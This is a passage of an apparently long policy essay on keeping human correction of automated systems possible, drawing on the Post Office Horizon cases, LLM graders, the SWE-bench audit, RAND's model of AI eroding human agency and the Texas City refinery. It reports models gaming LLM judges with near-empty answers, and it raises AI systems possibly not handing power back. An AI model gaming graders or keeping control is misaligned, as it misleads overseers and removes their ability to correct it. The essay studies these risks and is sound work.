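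There is a serious argument for keeping some form of presumption that computers work correctly. Almost every prosecution now includes computer evidence, such as phone records or a breath test result, and proving that each machine was reliable would take up a lot of court time. The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts in England and Wales, record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof. Other countries require more than England does. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Baroness Chakrabarti* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cites a minister's letter, according to which French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German systems must meet formal test protocols. He remarks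 that criminal courts in both countries continue to function.

Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption. It wanted any change to cover only what software generates, not what a device merely records. In early 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to amend the Victims and Courts Bill to set conditions for admitting computer evidence. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, supported the proposal in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). After meeting the minister, Arbuthnot believed that she preferred to change the court rules. He told the Lords that this would leave the presumption in place.

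The bill has since become law. On 1 May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the draft's aim as encouraging people to comply with conditions that already exist. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change Part 20, the part of the rules that the draft concerned. Nearly seven years after the Horizon judgment, a defendant who disputes a computer's output is therefore in much the same position.

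In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Kidron asks how anyone can argue that a system went wrong without proper access to it, which is a more useful question than whether to keep the presumption. A court could keep the presumption in ordinary cases but order the system's owner to hand over the error logs whenever a defendant seriously disputes the output. This would have helped Misra, and it would add no burden to the many trials where nobody doubts the machine.

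The Post Office is now opposing appeals by people it prosecuted when their branches used Capture, an earlier accounting program. A 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that Capture was probably faulty too. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, wrote in May 2026 that it was unclear how far the prosecutions had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence. The board that advises on compensation found this unpersuasive. If Railton is right about the other evidence, these disputes were not settled only by the metric. The Court of Appeal can examine that evidence, whereas Castleton's judge could not examine Fujitsu's error log.

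### Models that grade models

AI developers face a version of this problem when they measure their own systems. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing the answers with a key, but it can't mark a legal memo or medical advice that way. People can mark these, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model instead. It receives the question, usually with a list of criteria, and either scores one answer or picks the better of two.

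The quality of such a grader depends on how often it agrees with people who know the subject. For GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI published in 2025, professionals compared pairs of finished work without knowing which came from a model. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (71%). But when Anna Bavaresco and colleagues compared 11 models with human judgements in 20 datasets the same year, they found that some models were reliable on some tasks, while agreement varied a great deal with the property being judged and the expertise of the human judges.

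A percentage of agreement can look better than it is. If people pass 90% of answers and the grader also passes 90%, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A grader that agreed with people on 85% of those answers would have a kappa of 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

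Graders also tend to fail on the questions where people most need them. Michael Krumdick and colleagues, in *No Free Labels* (2025), found that models agreed much better with experts when grading questions they could answer correctly. Giving the grader a correct answer written by a person helped a lot, and a weaker grader with good reference answers could do better than a stronger one using its own. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Newer models probably know more of the answers, which should reduce the first problem, but it's less clear that it would reduce this favouritism.

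Agreement measured on ordinary answers may not last once developers train a model to get high scores from the grader. Yulai Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), found that several graders often accepted an "answer" that was only a colon or an opening phrase with no solution after it. A model in training can find such tricks by trial and error, and its scores will then rise without its work improving.

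A hospital might complain that a medical model with excellent scores gives dangerous advice. Running the grader again would only show the developer whether the grader is consistent. Having a different model grade the answers helps less than it seems to, since models share many errors. The dispute is no longer settled only by the metric when doctors mark a sample of the answers blind and the developer has agreed beforehand to drop the grader if the doctors disagree with it too often.

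### An audit that overruled the score

OpenAI did something close to this with SWE-bench Verified, which for about two years was the standard test of how well AI systems write software. It contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. The AI system writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI had released this version in 2024, after software developers screened the problems for quality.

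In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from a coding benchmark that its models often failed to solve. Engineers read the problems and their tests and found that at least 59.4% of the problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that wasn't in the problem description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

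The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, and a broken test is one reason for failing. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If those tests rejected every correct solution that did not match a hidden detail, a perfect programmer who had not seen the original fixes would score about 84%. A model that had memorised the fixes could score higher. Broken tests lower the score and memorisation raises it, so the total could look reasonable but mean very little.

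People could settle the dispute over SWE-bench without relying on the scores because the problems and tests were public and any competent engineer could read them. OpenAI also had little to lose by dropping the benchmark. Scores had been clustering near the top, other benchmarks were available, and no one had been imprisoned because of a SWE-bench result. OpenAI had a stake in the dispute because its models competed on the benchmark, but outsiders could check its examples.

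### Coding appeals, audits and hearings

To track this sign, researchers could draw a random sample of appeals, audits and hearings each year and record what evidence each one used. They would first pick out the cases in which somebody disputed a metric or an automated system, and then answer a few questions about each:

- Did the objector offer evidence other than the metric's own readings, or ask for records that might contain some?
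- Did the objector get the records?
- Did the procedure admit the evidence?
- Does the written decision rely on anything apart from the metric?

The indicator would be the share of these disputes in which only the metric's readings counted. Suppose researchers read 400 benefits appeals, find 120 that dispute the system's output, and classify 66 of them as metric-only. The share is 55%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With samples of that size, a change between two years would have to be about 13 points for them to be confident that it was real.

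People have to agree on the classification for the number to mean anything. Two coders might read the same 120 disputes separately, with these invented results:

| | Second coder: metric-only | Second coder: other evidence counted |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: metric-only | 54 | 12 |
| First coder: other evidence counted | 12 | 42 |

The coders agree on 96 of the 120, or 80%. They would be expected to agree on 50.5% by chance, so kappa is about 0.60. Researchers who analyse texts often want a kappa of at least 0.80 and treat anything below about 0.67 as too unreliable even for tentative conclusions. These coders would therefore need clearer instructions.

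Nobody seems to have tried this coding, so its reliability is unknown. Lawyers and political scientists have coded court decisions for decades, but Mark Hall and Ronald Wright, who reviewed 134 such projects in 2008, found that many had not reported a test of reliability. Coders should agree fairly easily on whether an objector asked for an error log and got it. They will probably disagree more about which evidence decided the matter, because a judge may mention a survey without relying on it. Publishing the answers to the factual questions separately would be sensible.

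The share can rise for harmless reasons. If a popular website encourages thousands of people to appeal without evidence, a larger share of decisions will rest on the metric alone, even though the tribunal is as open to other evidence as before. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the share among objectors who offered or requested other evidence. They should compare the same kind of tribunal over time, since a tax court and a school appeals panel have different rules.

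Written decisions also leave out many disputes. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid a theft charge and prison, so the court may have had no dispute about Horizon to record. Others repaid money they didn't owe and never went to court. A sample limited to contested trials would have missed both groups, so researchers should also sample complaints, helpline calls and cases that people dropped. In the early 2000s, calls to the Horizon helpline would probably have been more informative than the judgments.

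This indicator would also have missed Robodebt, but for a different reason. The tribunal members who heard those appeals looked beyond the averaged income and ruled against it, so a coder would have marked their decisions as open to other evidence. The department still required everyone else to disprove an average. A sample that included its internal reviews would have been more likely to show this.

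A language model could read thousands of decisions cheaply, which would shrink the margin of error and allow comparisons between regions. Like any grader, it could make mistakes, so each year people would have to code a random sample of a few hundred of the same decisions by hand and publish how often the model disagreed with them.

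## What could be tracked in practice

Researchers who worry that AI will displace human decisions have mostly proposed tracking how far AI has spread. Fewer of their proposals test whether people could still correct it.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend unsupervised, in addition to labour's share of GDP. For culture, they propose tracking the share of widely consumed content that people still create. Their political metrics include the complexity of new laws, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them. They also want to know how a change in one area affects the others, since people who lose their jobs may also lose political influence. They leave open how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from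 AI that replaces them.

The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* collects economic, cultural and social indicators of this kind. CIP's *Introducing the Global Pulse Indicators* describes a survey, repeated every two months, on trust in AI, whether people turn to it for personal advice, and whether AI agents act without human oversight. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a compound measure of the power of companies and others who shape AI, and notes that no such index exists yet.

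In *Concrete Research Projects*, Raymond Douglas (2025), one of Kulveit's co-authors, called for a representative portfolio of indicators. The portfolio would have to account for things that are important but hard to measure, which a dashboard built from available data tends to leave out.

### A committee that loses its people

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND paper by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), takes a more mathematical approach. It uses social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

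Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. An invented committee at the benefits agency shows how these metrics can change. Ana, Ben and Chloe decide by majority which faults to repair. The agency then gives Chloe's seat to an automated system, S, and later Ben's to a second system, T. Finally, it lets S decide alone.

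| Who decides | Minimal decisive coalitions | Size | Coalitions made up only of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana + Ben, Ana + Chloe, Ben + Chloe | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Ana, Ben, S | Ana + Ben, Ana + S, Ben + S | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Ana, S, T | Ana + S, Ana + T, S + T | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| S | S | 1 | 0 of 1 |

The size of the minimal coalitions stays at 2 until the last step, so anyone who tracked only size would get no warning. But their composition changes immediately. After the second replacement, Ana can't get anything done without a machine's vote, and the two machines can outvote her.

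The last row is an example of the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could consist entirely of people, such as three generals who settle everything between them, so an observer also needs to know who or what is in it to tell whether people have lost control to AI.

The committee's formal rules can also give too hopeful a picture. In the third row, Ana belongs to two of the three minimal coalitions, but if S and T come from the same supplier and always agree, she never affects a result.

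People can lose influence without losing any seats. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are back on the committee, but S reduces ten possible repairs to a shortlist of two. The voting coalitions look as healthy as in the first row, but the officials get to compare only one of the 45 possible pairs of repairs. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes it as the subtlest of the three ways in which AI could erode human agency, because people never learn of the options they weren't shown. To detect it, an auditor would have to treat drawing up the shortlist as a separate decision.

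Boudreaux suggests watching trends in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks a system has authority over. He also gives three reasons a loss of human control could become irreversible: AI systems might not hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it back, and removing the systems might cost too much. The last two are similar to the signs about delegated work and exit cost.

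The most useful recommendation in the RAND work may therefore be that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux write that restoring it requires maintaining human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate. Unaided skill tests and switch-off drills could form part of that test.

### What adoption figures leave out

The main objection to most existing proposals is that they don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends supplementing adoption figures with interviews of people who use AI in the sector concerned. It also suggests asking how well people can predict what a system will do. Control is of little use to people who can't predict its effects, and the post gives the example of a remote control for the universe with unexplained buttons.

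The override rate has the same ambiguity. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency overrode 10% of the system's decisions last year and 4% this year. If they override only decisions that are wrong, then

override rate = error rate × share of errors caught

Suppose reviewers found errors in 10% of cases last year and 4% this year. Last year's figure could come from an error rate of 12.5% and reviewers who caught 80% of the errors. This year, the error rate could have fallen to 5% while reviewers still caught 80%, or it could have stayed at 12.5% while reviewers caught only 32%. Planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

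In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to measure harmful use of AI itself. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for whether they could leave someone with false beliefs, judgements that were not really their own, or actions that went against their values. In one hypothetical example, a person who cares about a forest asks an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment misstates their position. The person can still write such a comment themselves, but this time their view has not reached the authorities.

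The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues are unsure why, since the kind of person who sends feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe problems a thumbs-up more often than average. A company guided by user satisfaction could therefore make the problem worse while its ratings improved.

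This approach is better than counting users, but it has limits as a public indicator. The researchers could see only single conversations, so they mostly rated the potential for harm rather than what people went on to do. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, work for Anthropic, which was measuring its own product. Outsiders cannot repeat the study without the company's data.

### Measures for the five signs

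Each of the five signs has a measure that someone could collect yearly with existing methods. The main difficulty is that nobody collects these measures regularly. In the table, "series" means figures already published at regular intervals.

| Sign | Best available measure | Does a series exist? | Who could keep it | What else could move it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less independent data | Number of important proxies with no independent measure | Partly: survey response rates (monthly) and agency staffing (yearly) | National audit office | The public answers fewer surveys of every kind | Count a source as independent when it uses the proxy's own data |
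| Fewer people able to do delegated work | Share of a random sample who reach the standard unaided | No, only scattered studies | Professional body | The rules become simpler, or people are out of practice | Coach the people who will take the test |
| Failed reforms and slow repair | Median repair time, counting open faults | No; the nearest is a yearly US complaint-handling score | Ombudsman or audit office | The remaining faults are harder | Declare a fault repaired when new guidance comes out |
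| Rising exit cost | Extra backlog in a switch-off drill, plus the estimated cost of leaving | No, though EU financial firms must test exit plans | The sector's regulator | The system has become more useful | Send the best staff to the chosen offices |
| Metric-only disputes | Share of sampled disputes in which only the metric's readings counted | No | University researchers | Many people appeal without evidence | Admit other evidence and then ignore it |

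Independent data is the easiest to track, because statistical agencies already publish much of the raw material. Someone would still have to list the important proxies and decide which other measures are independent of them. A small team could probably do this for one country in a year.

The second indicator is repair time, the time between finding a fault and fixing it. Auditors, courts and ombudsmen already date their findings, so a researcher could reconstruct ten or twenty years of repairs from old reports. Most of the work would be deciding when each fault was actually fixed.

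Coding disputes ranks third. The records exist too, but nobody knows whether two coders would agree often enough, and many disputes never reach a written decision. Skill tests rank fourth because they take staff away from their work and need the employer's cooperation. Exit cost ranks last because a drill delays real claims and measures only part of the cost.

The order partly depends on how closed the institution is. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that courts and hospitals are easier to study than whole societies because they keep records and fewer outside influences affect the results. Trust in democracy has too many possible causes for anyone to isolate the effect of AI. Lai and colleagues also reviewed 86 papers about the harms of generative AI to public information and found that only nine claimed to measure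 any impact, all in one-off experiments. The five signs are likewise more practical to track in one agency, court system or profession than in a whole country.

Skill tests should start soon, even though they are harder to carry out than three of the other measures, because researchers in 2036 won't be able to test how well caseworkers decided claims in 2026. They will still be able to code the disputes of 2026 if somebody keeps the files. Lai and colleagues stress that no one can measure a change without a baseline.

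### Two years at the benefits agency

A scorecard for the benefits agency might look like this (the figures are invented). For comparison, the first row shows the agency's preferred proxy, the share of claims it decides within ten days.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Could chance explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided within ten days | 92% | 94% | No, this covers every claim |
| Important proxies with an independent measure | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | No, this is a full count |
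| Caseworkers who pass the unaided test (400 tested each year) | 70% | 61% | Unlikely |
| Known faults repaired within 12 months | 7 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Yes |
| Fewer claims decided in offices without the system | 45% | 49% | Yes, with four offices |
| Metric-only share of 120 disputes | 46% | 55% | Yes |

All five signs moved in the wrong direction, but only two changes are clear. The agency lost an independent measure when the household survey ended. The pass rate fell by 9 points, and chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7. The repair figures cover only 12 faults a year, far too few for a change of this size to mean much.

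Even the clear changes can be due to luck. Four of the measures come from samples or small numbers. If each has a 5% chance of crossing its margin of error by luck in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 19%.

An auditor with this scorecard would have good reason to read a few hundred rejected claims, and would then probably find the missing-document rule. The scorecard alone gives no reason to switch the system off.

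Averaging the five readings into a single score would cause two problems, one of which is that it can hide missing data. *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a country index that gives an indicator weight only where a country has data for it, so that countries are not penalised for gaps. That is reasonable when poor countries lack statistics, but here it would let an agency raise its score by dropping its worst measure. Suppose an agency scores 80, 70, 60 and 30 out of 100 on four measures, for an average of 60. If it stops collecting the last one, its average rises to 70. A scorecard for correction capacity should instead count a measure's disappearance as a warning.

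The other problem is that correction needs all of its steps. Suppose the agency has a 90% chance of noticing a fault, a 90% chance of diagnosing it, a 90% chance of deciding on a repair, and a 20% chance of carrying it out. The average is about 73%. The chance that it completes all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 15%

Publishing the readings side by side, worst first, would be more informative than a total, because good data can't make up for having no one to correct the drift.

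### Combining signs

Two signs together can still be more reliable than one. In the earlier example of 100 policy areas, 5 were failing, and a single sign that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the others was right in only 17% of its alarms. Suppose a second sign is equally good, its errors are independent of the first sign's, and an auditor acts only when both give an alarm:

- The two signs agree on 5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2 failing areas.
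- They agree on 95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.8 healthy areas.
- Of the 7.0 alarms, 3.2 are true, or about 46%.

But requiring both signs means the auditor misses 1.8 of the 5 failing areas on average, compared with 1 when using a single sign. Acting when *either* sign gives an alarm catches 4.8 of the 5 but also flags 34.2 healthy areas, so only about 12% of the alarms are true.

Requiring both signs saves work when one is much easier to check than the other. The auditor could check independent data in all 100 areas and run skill tests only in the 23 or so that look bad. This would raise the same seven alarms with less than a quarter of the skill tests.

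The gain disappears if both signs give false alarms for the same reason. Suppose a budget cut ends surveys and closes training courses in ten healthy areas but hasn't yet damaged anyone's ability to repair a fault. Both signs would give a false alarm in all ten. If each sign still flags 19 healthy areas in total, each has nine other false alarms, and these overlap by chance in about one area. That makes 11 shared false alarms and 3.2 true ones, so about 23% of the shared alarms are correct.

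At the benefits agency, a single budget cut could explain both clear changes on the scorecard. An auditor should find out whether it does before treating them as two pieces of evidence. A budget cut can also be the reason correction fails, so finding that it caused both changes doesn't settle whether the alarm is false.

Some pairs of indicators overlap by construction. The cost of training new caseworkers is a large part of the exit cost, so a shortage of skilled people affects both measures. Losing an independent survey also leaves claimants with less evidence in a dispute. Repair times and skill tests share less of their data, though understaffing could affect both.

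### Low injury rates at Texas City

All of these indicators are themselves proxies, and people can pursue them at the expense of what they are supposed to measure. This happened at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Workers had been starting up a unit in which a tall tower overfilled. At one point the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed about 8 feet.

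The refinery had been doing well by the measure that BP watched most closely, its recorded injury rate. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) puts that rate before the accident at one third of the industry average. The rate improved so much in 2004 that BP made an additional payment to the entire workforce. Three people died at the site that year, but the rate excluded deaths.

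The injury rate mostly reflects *personal* safety, which covers things like falls and vehicle accidents. Explosions are a matter of *process* safety, which means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment. A plant can get much better at preventing falls while its pipes corrode.

BP had figures on process safety too. The number of leaks from the equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In August 2004 Texas City's process safety manager showed colleagues that the refinery accounted for over 90% of that year's financial losses from process accidents across BP's refineries. Consultants surveyed more than 1,000 employees and reported in January 2005 that many feared a catastrophe. A plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

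BP's senior executives considered intervening further but, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, did not because the injury rate had improved. BP had independent measures and people who understood the danger, but the executives still gave more weight to a favourable proxy.

### What safety researchers concluded

The Baker panel, an independent panel that BP set up after the accident, criticised the company for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks the problem was that the injury rate measured the wrong kind of hazard, rather than that it was a lagging indicator, so a leading indicator of falls would have been no better. He points out that the panel itself recommended a lagging indicator, a count of fires, explosions, leaks and process injuries.

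Hopkins sorts safety indicators by what they count instead. At the benefits agency, his three types would be:

- **Safety activity:** the share of planned skill tests that the agency held on time.
- **Failures found by checking:** the share of caseworkers who failed the test.
- **Failures in use:** the number of eligible people whose claims the agency wrongly rejected.

He prefers to count failures in use wherever they happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. Where failures are rare, he would count the events that precede them, going back no further than necessary. He argues that if Chinese coal mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that the mines had become safer.

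Other safety researchers disagreed about whether to drop the distinction between leading and lagging indicators. Timing still matters for correction capacity, because a society may not get to count many permanent losses and learn from them. But Hopkins's rule still helps in choosing measures. Unrepaired faults are common enough to count across a whole government, so repair time can be a national measure. A single agency with a dozen known faults has to rely more on test failures.

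His rule also favours measures that are harder to game. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people complete a course can shorten the course, and may believe the short version is good enough. But a manager who wants to understate the rate of equipment failure usually has to lie. For the same reason, the number of caseworkers who fail an outside test is a better indicator than the number who attended training.

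Removing the bonus tied to an indicator has a drawback, since an indicator without consequences may stay accurate only because everyone ignores it. Texas City completed 95% of its process safety repairs and other follow-up actions on time until the refinery dropped this measure from its bonus formula in 2003. The figure then fell to 79%, and the process safety manager linked the two. Some of the earlier work may have been hasty, so it is unclear how much safety the refinery lost. Still, the number of leaks didn't affect anyone's bonus, and managers let it rise by half in two years.

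Hopkins suggests that the first response to a poor figure on safety activity should be to investigate, since staff may lack the resources to do better. The same approach seems right for the five signs. Managers would have less reason to hide a bad reading if it led to an inspection or more money for training instead of a fine.

Precise definitions also help. The Baker panel's definition of a fire included soot inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but excluded a burning rubbish bin in an office. Partly in response to the panel and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, CCPS, the chemical industry's centre for process safety, developed common measures that contributed to an American standard published in 2010. Such accidents still occurred. Twenty years after the Texas City accident, the board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connected it with a later fatal fire at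 the BP-Husky Toledo refinery in Ohio.

### Three defences against gaming

Auditors could *rotate measures*, so that an agency doesn't know which ones will count. If they draw five of 20 possible measures at random each year, an agency that prepares for five will, on average, have prepared for only 1.25 of those drawn. But rotation leaves gaps in the data, and a measure drawn every fourth year on average would be useless for spotting a five-year trend. Auditors could keep two measures fixed and rotate the other three, or collect all 20 and publish only the five drawn.

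Auditors could also use *unannounced tests*, which work best for measuring skills. A manager can't coach the 400 caseworkers chosen for a test if their names are announced that morning. Surprise is much less useful for repair times or independent data, where the agency would manipulate the figures through definitions and paperwork. Surprise also makes results look worse, so auditors should compare unannounced tests only with each other.

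The third option is an *outside custodian*, such as an audit office that chooses the samples, keeps the data and decides when a fault counts as repaired. This protects all five measures to some extent, but it also gives governments a single target. The US president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of an unwelcome revision, and an Australian government disbanded a council that might have warned about Robodebt.

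If only one defence is feasible, the custodian is probably the best choice, because rotation and surprise both need someone independent to run them. Two custodians with separate funding would be safer. For example, a university could keep copies of the audit office's data and repeat a small part of its work, so that the series would survive if either one closed.

### Who would act on a warning

The people who receive a warning may prefer to ignore it. Douglas notes that governments might have an incentive to reduce human influence in the long term, which affects how researchers should present indicators to them. More simply, a minister could ignore a warning about the benefits system because the system saves money every year, while a repair would cost money now and help a successor.

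Texas City shows that an organisation can accept a warning and still do too little. The refinery's managers agreed with the consultants' findings. Meanwhile, BP's refining leadership had asked for a 25% cut in the 2005 budget, and the refinery's head got less than half of that money restored. The safety board later recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety, so that someone on BP's board would understand the warnings.

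Deciding on the response in advance can make a warning harder to ignore. A law could require an inspection whenever two of the signs clearly worsen in the same year, and give the minister 90 days to publish a reply to the findings. With seven alarms in 100 policy areas, the inspections would be affordable even though more than half of the alarms would be false. For fields such as military decisions and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest going further and having policymakers consider setting a minimum number of people for every decisive coalition.

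Rules like these work only for a limited time. A parliament can repeal an inspection law, and a department can publish a reply that avoids the question. Douglas expects red tape meant to prevent the loss of human influence to fail in the long term but considers it crucial in the short term.

Warnings should therefore also go to people who gain from acting on them. In Argentina, opposition politicians kept publishing inflation estimates when the government fined economists for doing so. In Britain, 555 subpostmasters obtained the error log that the Post Office had resisted handing over. Opposition parties, unions and insurers will sometimes exaggerate a bad reading, so the custodian should publish the underlying data with the scorecard to let others check the claim.
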